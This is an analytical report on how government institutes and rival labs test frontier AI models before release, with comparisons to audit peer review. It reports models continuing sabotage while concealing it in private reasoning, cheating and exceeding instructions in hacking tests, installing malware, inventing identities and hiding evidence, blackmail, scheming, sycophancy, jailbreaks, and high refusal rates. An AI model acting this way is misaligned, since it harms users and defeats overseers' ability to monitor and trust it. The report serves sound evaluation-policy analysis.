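
UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no confirmed case when the model began a task from scratch. When UK AISI placed the model in a task where sabotage was already under way, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, the model considered the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not mention it to the user. The comparison between models is loose because UK AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the older model. UK AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes showed signs of knowing it was being tested.

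In separate hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service, which set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI's own coding tests had already found a related problem: GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two models rank in opposite order in the two sets of tests, possibly because the tests measured different behaviour.

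UK AISI's results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos are harder to classify as pre-release or post-release, because they came after the model was announced but before it was publicly available. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from the general public because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its results six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express.

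Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported in August that, in a later test, Mythos had tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then tried to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. It was the first time UK AISI had seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting. The newspaper did not say whether the tested version was already on the market.

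The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses what was probably the same incident, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking test. The institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and could not resume most of its evaluation activity until around October 1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the pause. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its risk framework. The institute still contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with sections on the model's alignment and on how easily people can monitor it.

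*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a more worrying result. The model had created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It touched no real systems. The article appeared on September 29, 26 days after the release, but UK AISI may have run the tests and told OpenAI about them well before then.

The same uncertainty affects GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on December 1. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all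 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

OpenAI already knew that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous in this way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's decision to rate the model Critical for hacking before releasing it. The British result was more useful to people outside the company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it a significant step up and advised organisations to take old systems offline, though that advice would have been more useful before the release.

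According to passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI also saw that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to some jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. The quoted text does not specify whether the company's staff or an outside evaluator noticed the problem.

### The effort needed to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence that safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute also noted that safeguards vary between models and that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

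The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend almost as much on the kind of request as on the model. The leader of UK AISI's red team said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their efforts on a few dangerous subjects, so a figure for biology is a poor guide to the rest of the model's safeguards.

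The later figures do not show a further rise. UK AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and often only "hours" for GPT-5.6 in July, although OpenAI described the newer safeguards as its most robust yet. Both figures concern hacking, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the biology figure. But the testers had learned from attacking the previous model, and OpenAI's detailed feedback on GPT-5.6 would have made the work faster. The safeguards may therefore have improved, with UK AISI getting better at attacking them just as quickly.

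OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own and external tests. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Its safety overview gives no figure for expert hours to add to the series.

Better safeguards should also reduce the number of problems evaluators find. An evaluator who needs ten minutes for each jailbreak could report dozens in a day, while one who needs six hours would find one or two. A fall in the number of reports may therefore mean that the model is harder to jailbreak, provided the evaluator is as skilled as before and has spent as long looking.

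### Public totals and secret results

The British government has given only vague totals. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a parliamentary answer on March 27 that UK AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding "dozens" through pre-deployment evaluations, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

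DSIT's annual report (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, so the "dozens" may well include the reports from OpenAI's project in summer 2025, and adding the two numbers could count the same findings twice. The jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 probably came too late to be included. The term "pre-deployment" also calls for caution because, as the ChatGPT Agent example shows, an evaluator can begin work before a release and find the flaw afterwards.

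The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This is strong evidence that models have serious weaknesses when developers release them, or at least when testing begins. But if every model fails, the result doesn't show which developer is more careful. Judging that would require knowing how long each model withstood testing or how severe its failures were.

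The United States has published even less. CAISI did not say how many problems it found when it announced its more than 40 evaluations. The clearest count available, two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, came from OpenAI. According to NIST, evaluators from across the US government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. CAISI may therefore have told developers and other agencies about many problems without telling the public.

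Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker and some testing takes place in classified settings. But CAISI could publish the number of findings, their severity and the dates of the repairs without describing its methods. Those figures would be of little use to an attacker, and they would make it possible to judge whether the evaluations work.

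The rules of the newer US review framework are also secret. Protect Democracy, a group that requested the records and then sued for them, received 132 pages in September 2026. After the group shared the documents, Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything of interest was blacked out. The pages showed that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions, but little else. The lack of public American findings is therefore not evidence that the reviewers found nothing.

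### How far to trust the parties' accounts

The companies decide which findings to describe, and a flaw they quickly fixed reflects better on them than one they left alone. UK AISI also has reasons to praise the collaboration. It needs the companies' consent to test their models and the government's money to employ its staff, so complaining about a developer or admitting that its testing had added little would be awkward. When OpenAI and UK AISI both call a project a success, their judgment is weaker evidence than that of an outsider with nothing to gain.

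OpenAI reported that a jailbreak defeated its safeguards in six hours, that UK AISI could not verify the repair, and that the institute expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These details are believable because they embarrass OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to invent or volunteer them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports UK AISI's own account of the GPT-5.5 test, which agrees with OpenAI's. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that government evaluators with early access have found serious weaknesses before release.

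It is harder to know what would have happened without the government evaluators. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it notice problems it might otherwise miss. The company is in the best position to judge, but it has not published a list of the problems UK AISI reported that shows which ones its own staff were already investigating. Even a rough list would be better evidence than general statements of thanks. For now, GPT-5.6 is the strongest case that evaluators find problems the company might have missed, because OpenAI described in detail how hard it had looked for the same kind of problem.

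The accounts also provide only limited evidence that early access itself helps evaluators find more problems. OpenAI said that continuing collaborations can be more valuable than single evaluations before a launch, and both 2025 projects lasted through at least one release. UK AISI's success may be due as much to months of practice on the same company's safeguards as to when it received each model.

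Government testing before release has also not stopped serious problems from appearing later. Amazon reported a jailbreak when Mythos 5 and Fable were already in use, and its report apparently triggered the June export controls on those models. Important findings can therefore come from a company with ordinary commercial reasons to use the product, though this case is not evidence that CAISI or UK AISI had tested the models and missed the jailbreak.

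### The American request to test first

In September 2026, UK AISI's access to new models became less certain. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked the leading labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. The next day, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month.

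Mythos 5.1 was one of the models the institute missed. In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access 17 days after the Politico report. Narayan then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, so the number of models it received late is not public.

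Testing in sequence could work well if the Americans shared their results, because UK AISI could then focus on what the Americans had not examined. If the results were kept secret, UK AISI might spend much of its time finding the same problems again. It would also have less time before the release unless the developer was willing to wait.

The order of testing would affect the public record even if both institutes did equally good work. Suppose both would find the same jailbreak, but CAISI tests first and publishes nothing, and the developer fixes the jailbreak before UK AISI receives the model. The public count of problems found would be one lower than if UK AISI had tested first, although the model would be equally safe.

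In principle, the interruption could also help show what UK AISI contributes. If more problems were found after release in models it had not tested than in similar models it had tested, that would be evidence that its early access helps catch problems. But Mythos 5.1 is only one model, and American reviewers may have tested it in the meantime.

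## What rival labs have found in each other's models

Most of the evidence on rival review comes from one exercise. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and on August 27 both published the results. The results show what a competitor can find, but every model tested was already available to the public, so they include no case of a competitor finding a problem before release.

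### How the two companies tested each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested those two Claude models and published their results alongside those of its own four models.

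Both companies tested through the API instead of the ChatGPT and Claude apps, which can have extra instructions and filters. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interrupted the other's tests. The testers therefore had more access than an ordinary customer, but less than a government evaluator often gets. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's flagship o3-pro, which did not work well with its tools.

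The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to avoid major misunderstandings. This probably made the reports more accurate, but it also let each company object to unfavorable findings, and outsiders cannot tell whether either report changed as a result.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse requests played users and put the OpenAI models in unusual, invented situations. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, almost always without information about which model had produced them. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

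GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. In simulated products whose instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with terrorist attacks, homemade bombs, illegal drugs and spyware, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 often helped too, but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. In one of the more ordinary cases, GPT-4.1 recommended high-fee, high-risk investments for a 68-year-old widow who was worried about market swings, because the firm advising her wanted more revenue.

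Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. In the worst cases, a model first urged a deluded user to seek help but later encouraged the delusion. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Even o3 had lapses. When a simulated cancer patient described an elaborate poisoning plot by an oncologist, o3 gave advice on collecting evidence and never suggested that the patient might be paranoid.

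Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone to get its way. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a version of the test that Anthropic had modified for these models. Anthropic had already published its results on OpenAI's models in a separate research post. A competitor can do much of this testing on any public model, and the agreement mainly added relaxed filters and a chance to compare findings.

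Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, and that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. In a further search, o3 did less well, performing no better than the Claude models. An automated investigator examined each of the six models 50 times, for about half an hour each time, and got harmful information out of all six, including details from GPT-4.1 on turning anthrax into a weapon and a program from Opus 4 for a type of cyberattack.

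Some of Anthropic's results also reflected poorly on Claude. In one test, models had to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while an AI monitored them. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, though Anthropic attributed most of the gap to a testing set-up that disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI's most striking result was that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time on its hallucination tests, which measure how often a model makes up facts. The Claude models rarely stated anything false about real people, mainly because they rarely answered questions about them. On those questions, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones. On a separate set of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the music questions and 33% of the history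 questions.

OpenAI had switched off web browsing for these tests, and said that models with browsing did extremely well on the same questions. It also considered a refusal better than a wrong answer. The 70% figure is therefore mostly a finding about usefulness, and someone counting safety problems might leave it out.

The two Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret, and both slightly beat o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's rules. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On one jailbreak test, which used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations each, OpenAI's staff checked many of the failures by hand and concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the difference.

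OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible task. It ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. When Opus 4 misled the user, it also tended to avoid openly deceptive language in its reasoning, whereas o3 usually wrote down its plan to lie. This difference matters to developers that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of deception.

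News reports have simplified these results. OpenAI reported almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's in its scheming tests, but Mint wrote in September 2026 that the exercise had reportedly found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules.

### How much was new to the developers

Neither company published a count of additional findings, but their comments allow a rough sorting.

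| Subject of the tests | What the developer wrote about the results |
|---|---|
| Good results for OpenAI's reasoning models | OpenAI "had found similar results internally" |
| Help with misuse by OpenAI's models | Broadly matched OpenAI's existing work on disallowed content |
| Sycophancy in OpenAI's models | Already a major effort at OpenAI |
| Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation | OpenAI already tracked these closely |
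| Whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour | Less conventional scenarios that OpenAI found valuable |
| OpenAI's tests of Claude | Helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its models, which it did not list |

By OpenAI's account, Anthropic mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew or was working on. The unfamiliar scenarios were the clearest new contribution, but OpenAI described them as extra confirmation that its models behave well in unusual settings. OpenAI named no serious fault that it had learned about from Anthropic.

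This does not prove that there was none. A company has a reason to say that it was already working on a problem a competitor has just made public. "Working on sycophancy" is also a broad description, and a team can be doing that without having seen its model advise a patient about an imaginary murder plot. Anthropic was more willing to say that it had learned something, but it gave no examples, so nobody can judge how much.

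Each company had largely tested for the faults it knew from its own models. Anthropic had first reported whistleblowing, quasi-spiritual monologues and blackmail in Claude, and then looked for them in GPT. Most of OpenAI's scheming scenarios came from attempts to trip up its own smaller reasoning models. Rival review can therefore let one lab benefit from what another has learned from its own models. But a reviewer that has never seen a similar fault may well miss one that exists only in the reviewed model.

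The exercise may also have come early enough to influence the next models. Anthropic finished testing in early July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August with improvements in several of the areas Anthropic had tested. But OpenAI credited part of the improvement in resisting misuse to its own new training method and did not say that Anthropic's results had changed anything in GPT-5.

Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination of this kind to be a "small part" of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought it more practical to publish the tests so that other developers could run them. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standard tools, which it saw as a job for bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI.

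A developer could get many of the benefits of a competitor's ideas from published tests, without giving the competitor access to an unreleased model. But the developer would again run the tests and judge the results itself. It could also train its model, deliberately or not, to pass those tests.

### What the labs already share

Some American developers voluntarily tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they do not share unreleased models. The forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI was not a member in July 2026.

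This kind of sharing could raise the number of problems found before release without early access. If Google's staff discover an attack that works on several companies' products, they can warn Anthropic, which can then check its next model for the same weakness. The warning would not help Anthropic find a weakness that only the new model has, because nobody outside Anthropic has seen that model.

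### Musk's proposal

Musk has proposed going much further. In an interview with The Economist published on July 23, 2026, he said leading AI companies should hold a safety call every few weeks and give each other a week or two with new models before release. The government would act only if a company had flagged a problem the developer was not fixing. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks* adds that he wanted Chinese labs to take part and wanted reviewers to report risks to Washington and Beijing.

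Elon Musk again proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release on September 14 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. The participants would be xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. Each would give the others API access to its unreleased model. If they found a fault and the developer didn't address it, they could warn the public, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026).

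Reports differ on which tests the reviewers would use. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared "test harness", a set of safety evaluations that the companies could run on one another's systems. In the edited transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, published in Chinese, Musk wants each company to apply its own tests, and the accompanying article adds that he suggested making the testing tools open source. A shared set would make results easier to compare, but developers would know it in advance, and Musk's main complaint is that companies tune their models to familiar tests.

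Musk admitted the system might not be perfect but said the odds of finding problems would be far higher, La Tercera reported. He gave no figures. Whether he is right depends on how different the reviewers are. Suppose a developer has missed a fault, and each of four competitors has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it is about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) if they search independently, but stays close to 20% if they all run the same tests and notice the same things.

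The 2025 exercise gives some reason to expect differences. OpenAI focused its tests on hallucination and instruction-following, while Anthropic tested for misuse, sycophancy and strange behaviour in very long conversations. But both companies tested for jailbreaks and deception.

### The case for using competitors

Musk argues that government officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model is fit for release. This criticism does not seem to apply to government evaluators in general, since UK AISI broke OpenAI's safeguards in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. But labs do have some advantages, because they employ many of the people who build such models and can use their own powerful AI systems to search for problems. Anthropic's main test depended on a version of Claude that would not refuse to write harmful requests, which few outsiders could have obtained.

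Competitors also have a motive to look hard, because they gain from finding an embarrassing fault, whereas an independent evaluator may want to stay on good terms with the developer. Musk's plan would let a rival publish its concerns.

The strongest argument for having rival labs test each other's models is probably that a competitor brings tests the developer did not write. Musk compared this to proofreading, where writers stop seeing their own mistakes. Bowman and colleagues make a similar point about simulated scenarios, which can vary in so many ways that no single team could try all the useful ones. An independent evaluator or a government institute could also bring new tests, so this is a good argument for more reviewers but not for competitors in particular.

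Musk also pointed to the American film industry, which set up its own ratings to head off government censorship. But film ratings come from a common industry body rather than from rival studios, so the system is more like the industry-led evaluator that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed than like Musk's plan.

### Trade secrets and motives

The most obvious objection is that a reviewer would learn a competitor's secrets. Ehsan points out that testing reveals a model's abilities, guardrails and the ways it fails to the company best able to exploit them. The reviewer could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation.

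Musk replied that the test logs would show any attempt at distillation or theft. That assurance is awkward coming from him, because Okaz's *«ماسك» يقرّ باستخدام OpenAI لتحسين Grok* reported that he testified in a California federal court that xAI had used OpenAI's models to improve its own model, Grok. When asked more directly, though, he said that all AI companies do this. Logs should catch a reviewer who collects answers in bulk, but they would not stop the reviewer's staff from noticing that the new model is unusually good at biology and changing their own plans.

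It is less clear how much extra harm early access would do. Competitors can buy access to most models on release day, so a two-week review before release gives them a two-week head start. That may be worth a lot when several labs release new models in the same month, but the review doesn't give competitors the model itself or the methods used to train it. A developer could reduce the risk by having the competitor's staff work on the developer's premises, or by having a neutral body run the competitor's tests.

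Chinese participation makes the problem harder. The administration reportedly wanted even Britain's institute to wait for new models, so it would be unlikely to approve early access for companies in Beijing.

A reviewer might also exaggerate, because a public warning a few days before a competitor's launch could drive customers away even if the warning turned out to be wrong. Amazon develops its own models, and its jailbreak report apparently triggered the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Nobody has shown that Amazon exaggerated, but the episode shows how much one company's report can harm another.

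The 2025 exercise is mildly reassuring about whether rivals will treat each other's models fairly. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI explained that much of Claude's apparent weakness against jailbreaks was not real, though it could have kept quiet. The companies had also agreed to publish at the same time, so each knew the other was about to describe its models. Requiring reviewers to give the developer enough detail to reproduce a fault would discourage false alarms more reliably than goodwill.

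But that same mutual exposure could make both sides too lenient. OpenAI might go easy on Claude in the hope that Anthropic will later go easy on GPT. Accounting firms that review each other face a similar temptation. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could certify each other in a way that keeps smaller companies out without improving safety much. Such a bargain would be harder to keep with eight or nine companies in the scheme, and harder still if a lottery decided who reviewed whom. The polite tone of the 2025 reports could equally reflect fairness or leniency.

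### Competition law and liability

Competition law could be another obstacle. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), lawyers have warned that coordination between the big labs might count as restricting output, which would violate American antitrust rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government consider exempting safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said no exemption was needed and cited the airline industry as an example of competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

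Lehane's view seems more plausible for testing than for what a company does with the results. Telling a competitor that its model has a dangerous fault does not restrict output, but an agreement that no company may launch until its competitors are satisfied comes much closer to doing so. Musk's plan is safer in this respect because reviewers could raise the alarm but could not block a launch.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Someone familiar with the proposal said it had become part of the annual defence bill, but in September Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year. Because the exemption is for sharing information, it may not cover access to an unreleased model. Its focus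 on Chinese theft is also hard to reconcile with Musk's wish to include Chinese labs.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. An invitation-only review scheme would be open to the same criticism. Letting smaller developers join would help, if they could afford the staff to take part.

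Musk expects legal liability to make the scheme work, because if a developer releases a model after a competitor has documented a danger, people who are harmed could sue and prosecutors might take an interest. Ehsan thinks the same threat would discourage companies from joining, since the first one to invite a review creates a written record of known risks while those that stay out do not. Both effects are likely. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies in the scheme a good reason to fix what reviewers find, but lawyers may advise other companies not to join unless the law requires everyone to.

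### Time and workload

A review of one or two weeks would delay a release by at most that long, and by less if the developer was still finishing its safeguards. Musk thinks speed is essential and said that even six months would be too long to wait before starting the system. UK AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so skilled testers can find something serious in far less than a week. Anthropic's automated investigator would have needed about 25 hours for its 50 runs on one model, even doing them one after another.

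Evaluators also need time to interpret their results and write them up. The 2025 exercise took several weeks, and the companies published about seven weeks after testing ended. Anthropic was using its tools on unfamiliar models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using those tools in about 6% of transcripts. A reviewer with a week would have little time to separate such errors from real faults. Two weeks is ten business days, half the time an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard.

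The workload would grow quickly with the number of companies. If eight labs each released one model and reviewed the other seven, there would be 56 reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released models within about a month in the summer of 2026, so their safety teams could have spent much of that month reviewing competitors' models. Assigning one outside lab to each model would cut the total to eight reviews, but would lose most of the benefit of having many different searchers, which is the strongest support for Musk's claim about better odds.

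### The 2026 talks between OpenAI and Anthropic

The deal OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 was much more modest than Musk's plan because it left out unreleased models. Mint reported that it would have been legally binding. The ban on keeping each other's data would address some of the worry about distillation, but it could make disputed findings harder to settle if the reviewer had to delete its transcripts.

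The first newspapers to report that the talks were still open were probably wrong. The Information dated the idea to the recent past, apparently before that year's series of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting for the news that the companies had dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". There was no public sign of a signed agreement by early December.

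The failure does not prove that rival review cannot work, since the same two companies had managed a similar exchange a year earlier. Ehsan still argues that such an arrangement almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. Showing a competitor where a model breaks hurts a company commercially right away, while the benefit to safety is spread across everyone. That is a reasonable guess about what happened, but neither company has confirmed it. If the two could not agree on a standing arrangement for products that anyone can buy, an agreement to share unreleased ones looks much harder.

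There is still interest in having labs test each other's models. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". On September 15 Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, though he did not say whether this included cross-testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI reportedly supports, would instead require labs to submit new models to independent evaluators, according to InfoCom, which mentions no role for competitors.

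## What other industries show about rotating and rival reviewers

Nobody has published results from a rotating review of AI models, but researchers have studied outside inspections of accountants, factories and medical device makers, including what happens when the inspector is a competitor or inspects the same company repeatedly. Most of these inspections took place after the accounts were signed or while the products were already on sale, so the studies are a poor guide to the value of early access, but they are more useful for deciding who should do the reviewing.

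### Accountants who reviewed their competitors

An audit firm checks a company's accounts for its investors. For nearly 25 years, American audit firms also checked one another. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies had to let outsiders examine its procedures and a sample of its past work. The profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), ran this "peer review" programme and published the results. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which began its inspections in 2004.

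*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) covers 1,001 peer reviews of audit firms from 1997 to 2003. Other audit firms carried out 914 of the reviews, and teams from the AICPA or private associations did the rest. The reviewers reported at least one significant weakness in 548 firms but gave only 41 either of the two worst grades, which were for serious faults.

Competing reviewers gave less favourable opinions. The researchers treated two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they were within a certain distance of each other, and the difference was significant at every distance they tried, from 50 to 150 miles. The effect was nearly twice as large at 50 miles as at 150. The effect is measured as a shift on a ranking of opinions from best to worst, so it can't be converted into a number of extra weaknesses found.

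Competitors may have been harsher because they knew more, rather than because of commercial rivalry. A reviewer from the next town is likely to know the local industries and the kinds of accounts they produce. Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared peer reviews with later PCAOB reports on the same firms. Reviewers from the same area tended to be more negative than the PCAOB was later, and they seemed to bring more expertise specific to the firm. Neither study fully separates the two explanations.

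A competitor could also have invented or exaggerated faults. A bad opinion hurt a firm's business. Firms with a clean review gained an average of 3.5% in clients over the next year, while firms with one of the two worst grades lost 6.8%. Reviewed firms could object in a letter to the AICPA, but Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no firm that disagreed with its review. They also found that firms with clean reviews were less likely to have clients whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued over misleading accounts. Both results suggest that the reported weaknesses were mostly real, though a firm may have had other reasons not to dispute the findings of a reviewer it had chosen.

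AI labs would bring a similar mix of expertise and self-interest to reviewing each other. But there were hundreds of audit firms, most of them small, and only a handful of labs build the most capable models. The study also doesn't count the weaknesses that reviewers missed. Reviewers could give harsher opinions because they found more weaknesses or because they judged the same ones more severely.

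### Letting firms choose the reviewer

In most peer reviews, the reviewed firm chose the reviewer. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, examined 907 cases in which they could see whether a firm had kept the same reviewer for its next review. Of the 26 firms that had received one of the two worst grades, 18 (69%) changed reviewer. Of the 881 firms with better grades, 283 (32%) did. Although the first group is small, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Firms with poor reviews were also more likely to leave the programme after PCAOB inspections began.

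The researchers found only weak statistical evidence that firms got better opinions by switching or keeping reviewers than they would have by doing the opposite. Anantharaman gives a stronger reason for concern. Firms that chose their own reviewers, and firms whose reviewers probably had earlier ties to them, tended to get a peer review that was more favourable than their later PCAOB report. Reviewers who knew the firm's industry were less likely to be so generous. The comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB inspected later and reported different things, and a firm's work may have worsened in the meantime.

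*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews 47 studies of the two systems. One, from 1991, found no significant link between the type of reviewer and the result. In another, almost half of the firms surveyed said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which files the reviewer would see. An AI developer has a similar opportunity when it decides which checkpoint to give outside evaluators.

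The best-known failure of peer review involved two of the largest audit firms. In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron. The failure helped end the peer review system for auditors of public companies, though one case doesn't establish how often peer review missed serious problems.

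The AICPA banned reciprocal reviews, so a firm could not review another firm that had reviewed it. Hilary and Lennox found no violations in their sample. Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 exercise would have broken this rule, and so would Elon Musk's proposal that every leading lab test the others' models.

A full rotation would also break a ban on reciprocal reviews, only more slowly. If eight labs take turns until each has reviewed all the others, a lab that reviews a competitor this year knows that the competitor will review it in a later year, so the temptation to trade favours remains. Eight labs form 28 pairs. If only one lab in each pair may review the other, a lab has an average of 3.5 eligible reviewers instead of seven. That is still enough for a rotation, but with three labs each would have only one possible reviewer, and with two labs one would have none.

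### When a public inspector took over

The PCAOB reported more weaknesses per firm than peer reviewers had. Lennox and Pittman counted an average of 1.34 in 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007, compared with 0.98 in 1,982 peer reviews. The PCAOB listed each serious defect in each audit it examined, whereas peer reviewers listed problems that affected the firm's work in general. Because of this difference, the researchers warn against concluding that the PCAOB was tougher.

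The PCAOB also kept problems with a firm's quality controls out of its public reports if the firm fixed them within a year. Such problems made up a third of the weaknesses in the peer reviews. Excluding them lowers the peer-review average to 0.65 and widens the gap, but the comparison is still between individual defects and general problems.

Large firms seemed to do worst under the PCAOB, mainly because its inspectors examined more of their work:

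| Public companies the firm audited | Average number of audits examined | Average weaknesses reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 2–3 | 2.3 | 0.73 |
| 4–10 | 3.4 | 1.10 |
| 11–99 | 5.9 | 1.78 |
| 100 or more | Not disclosed | 10.50 |

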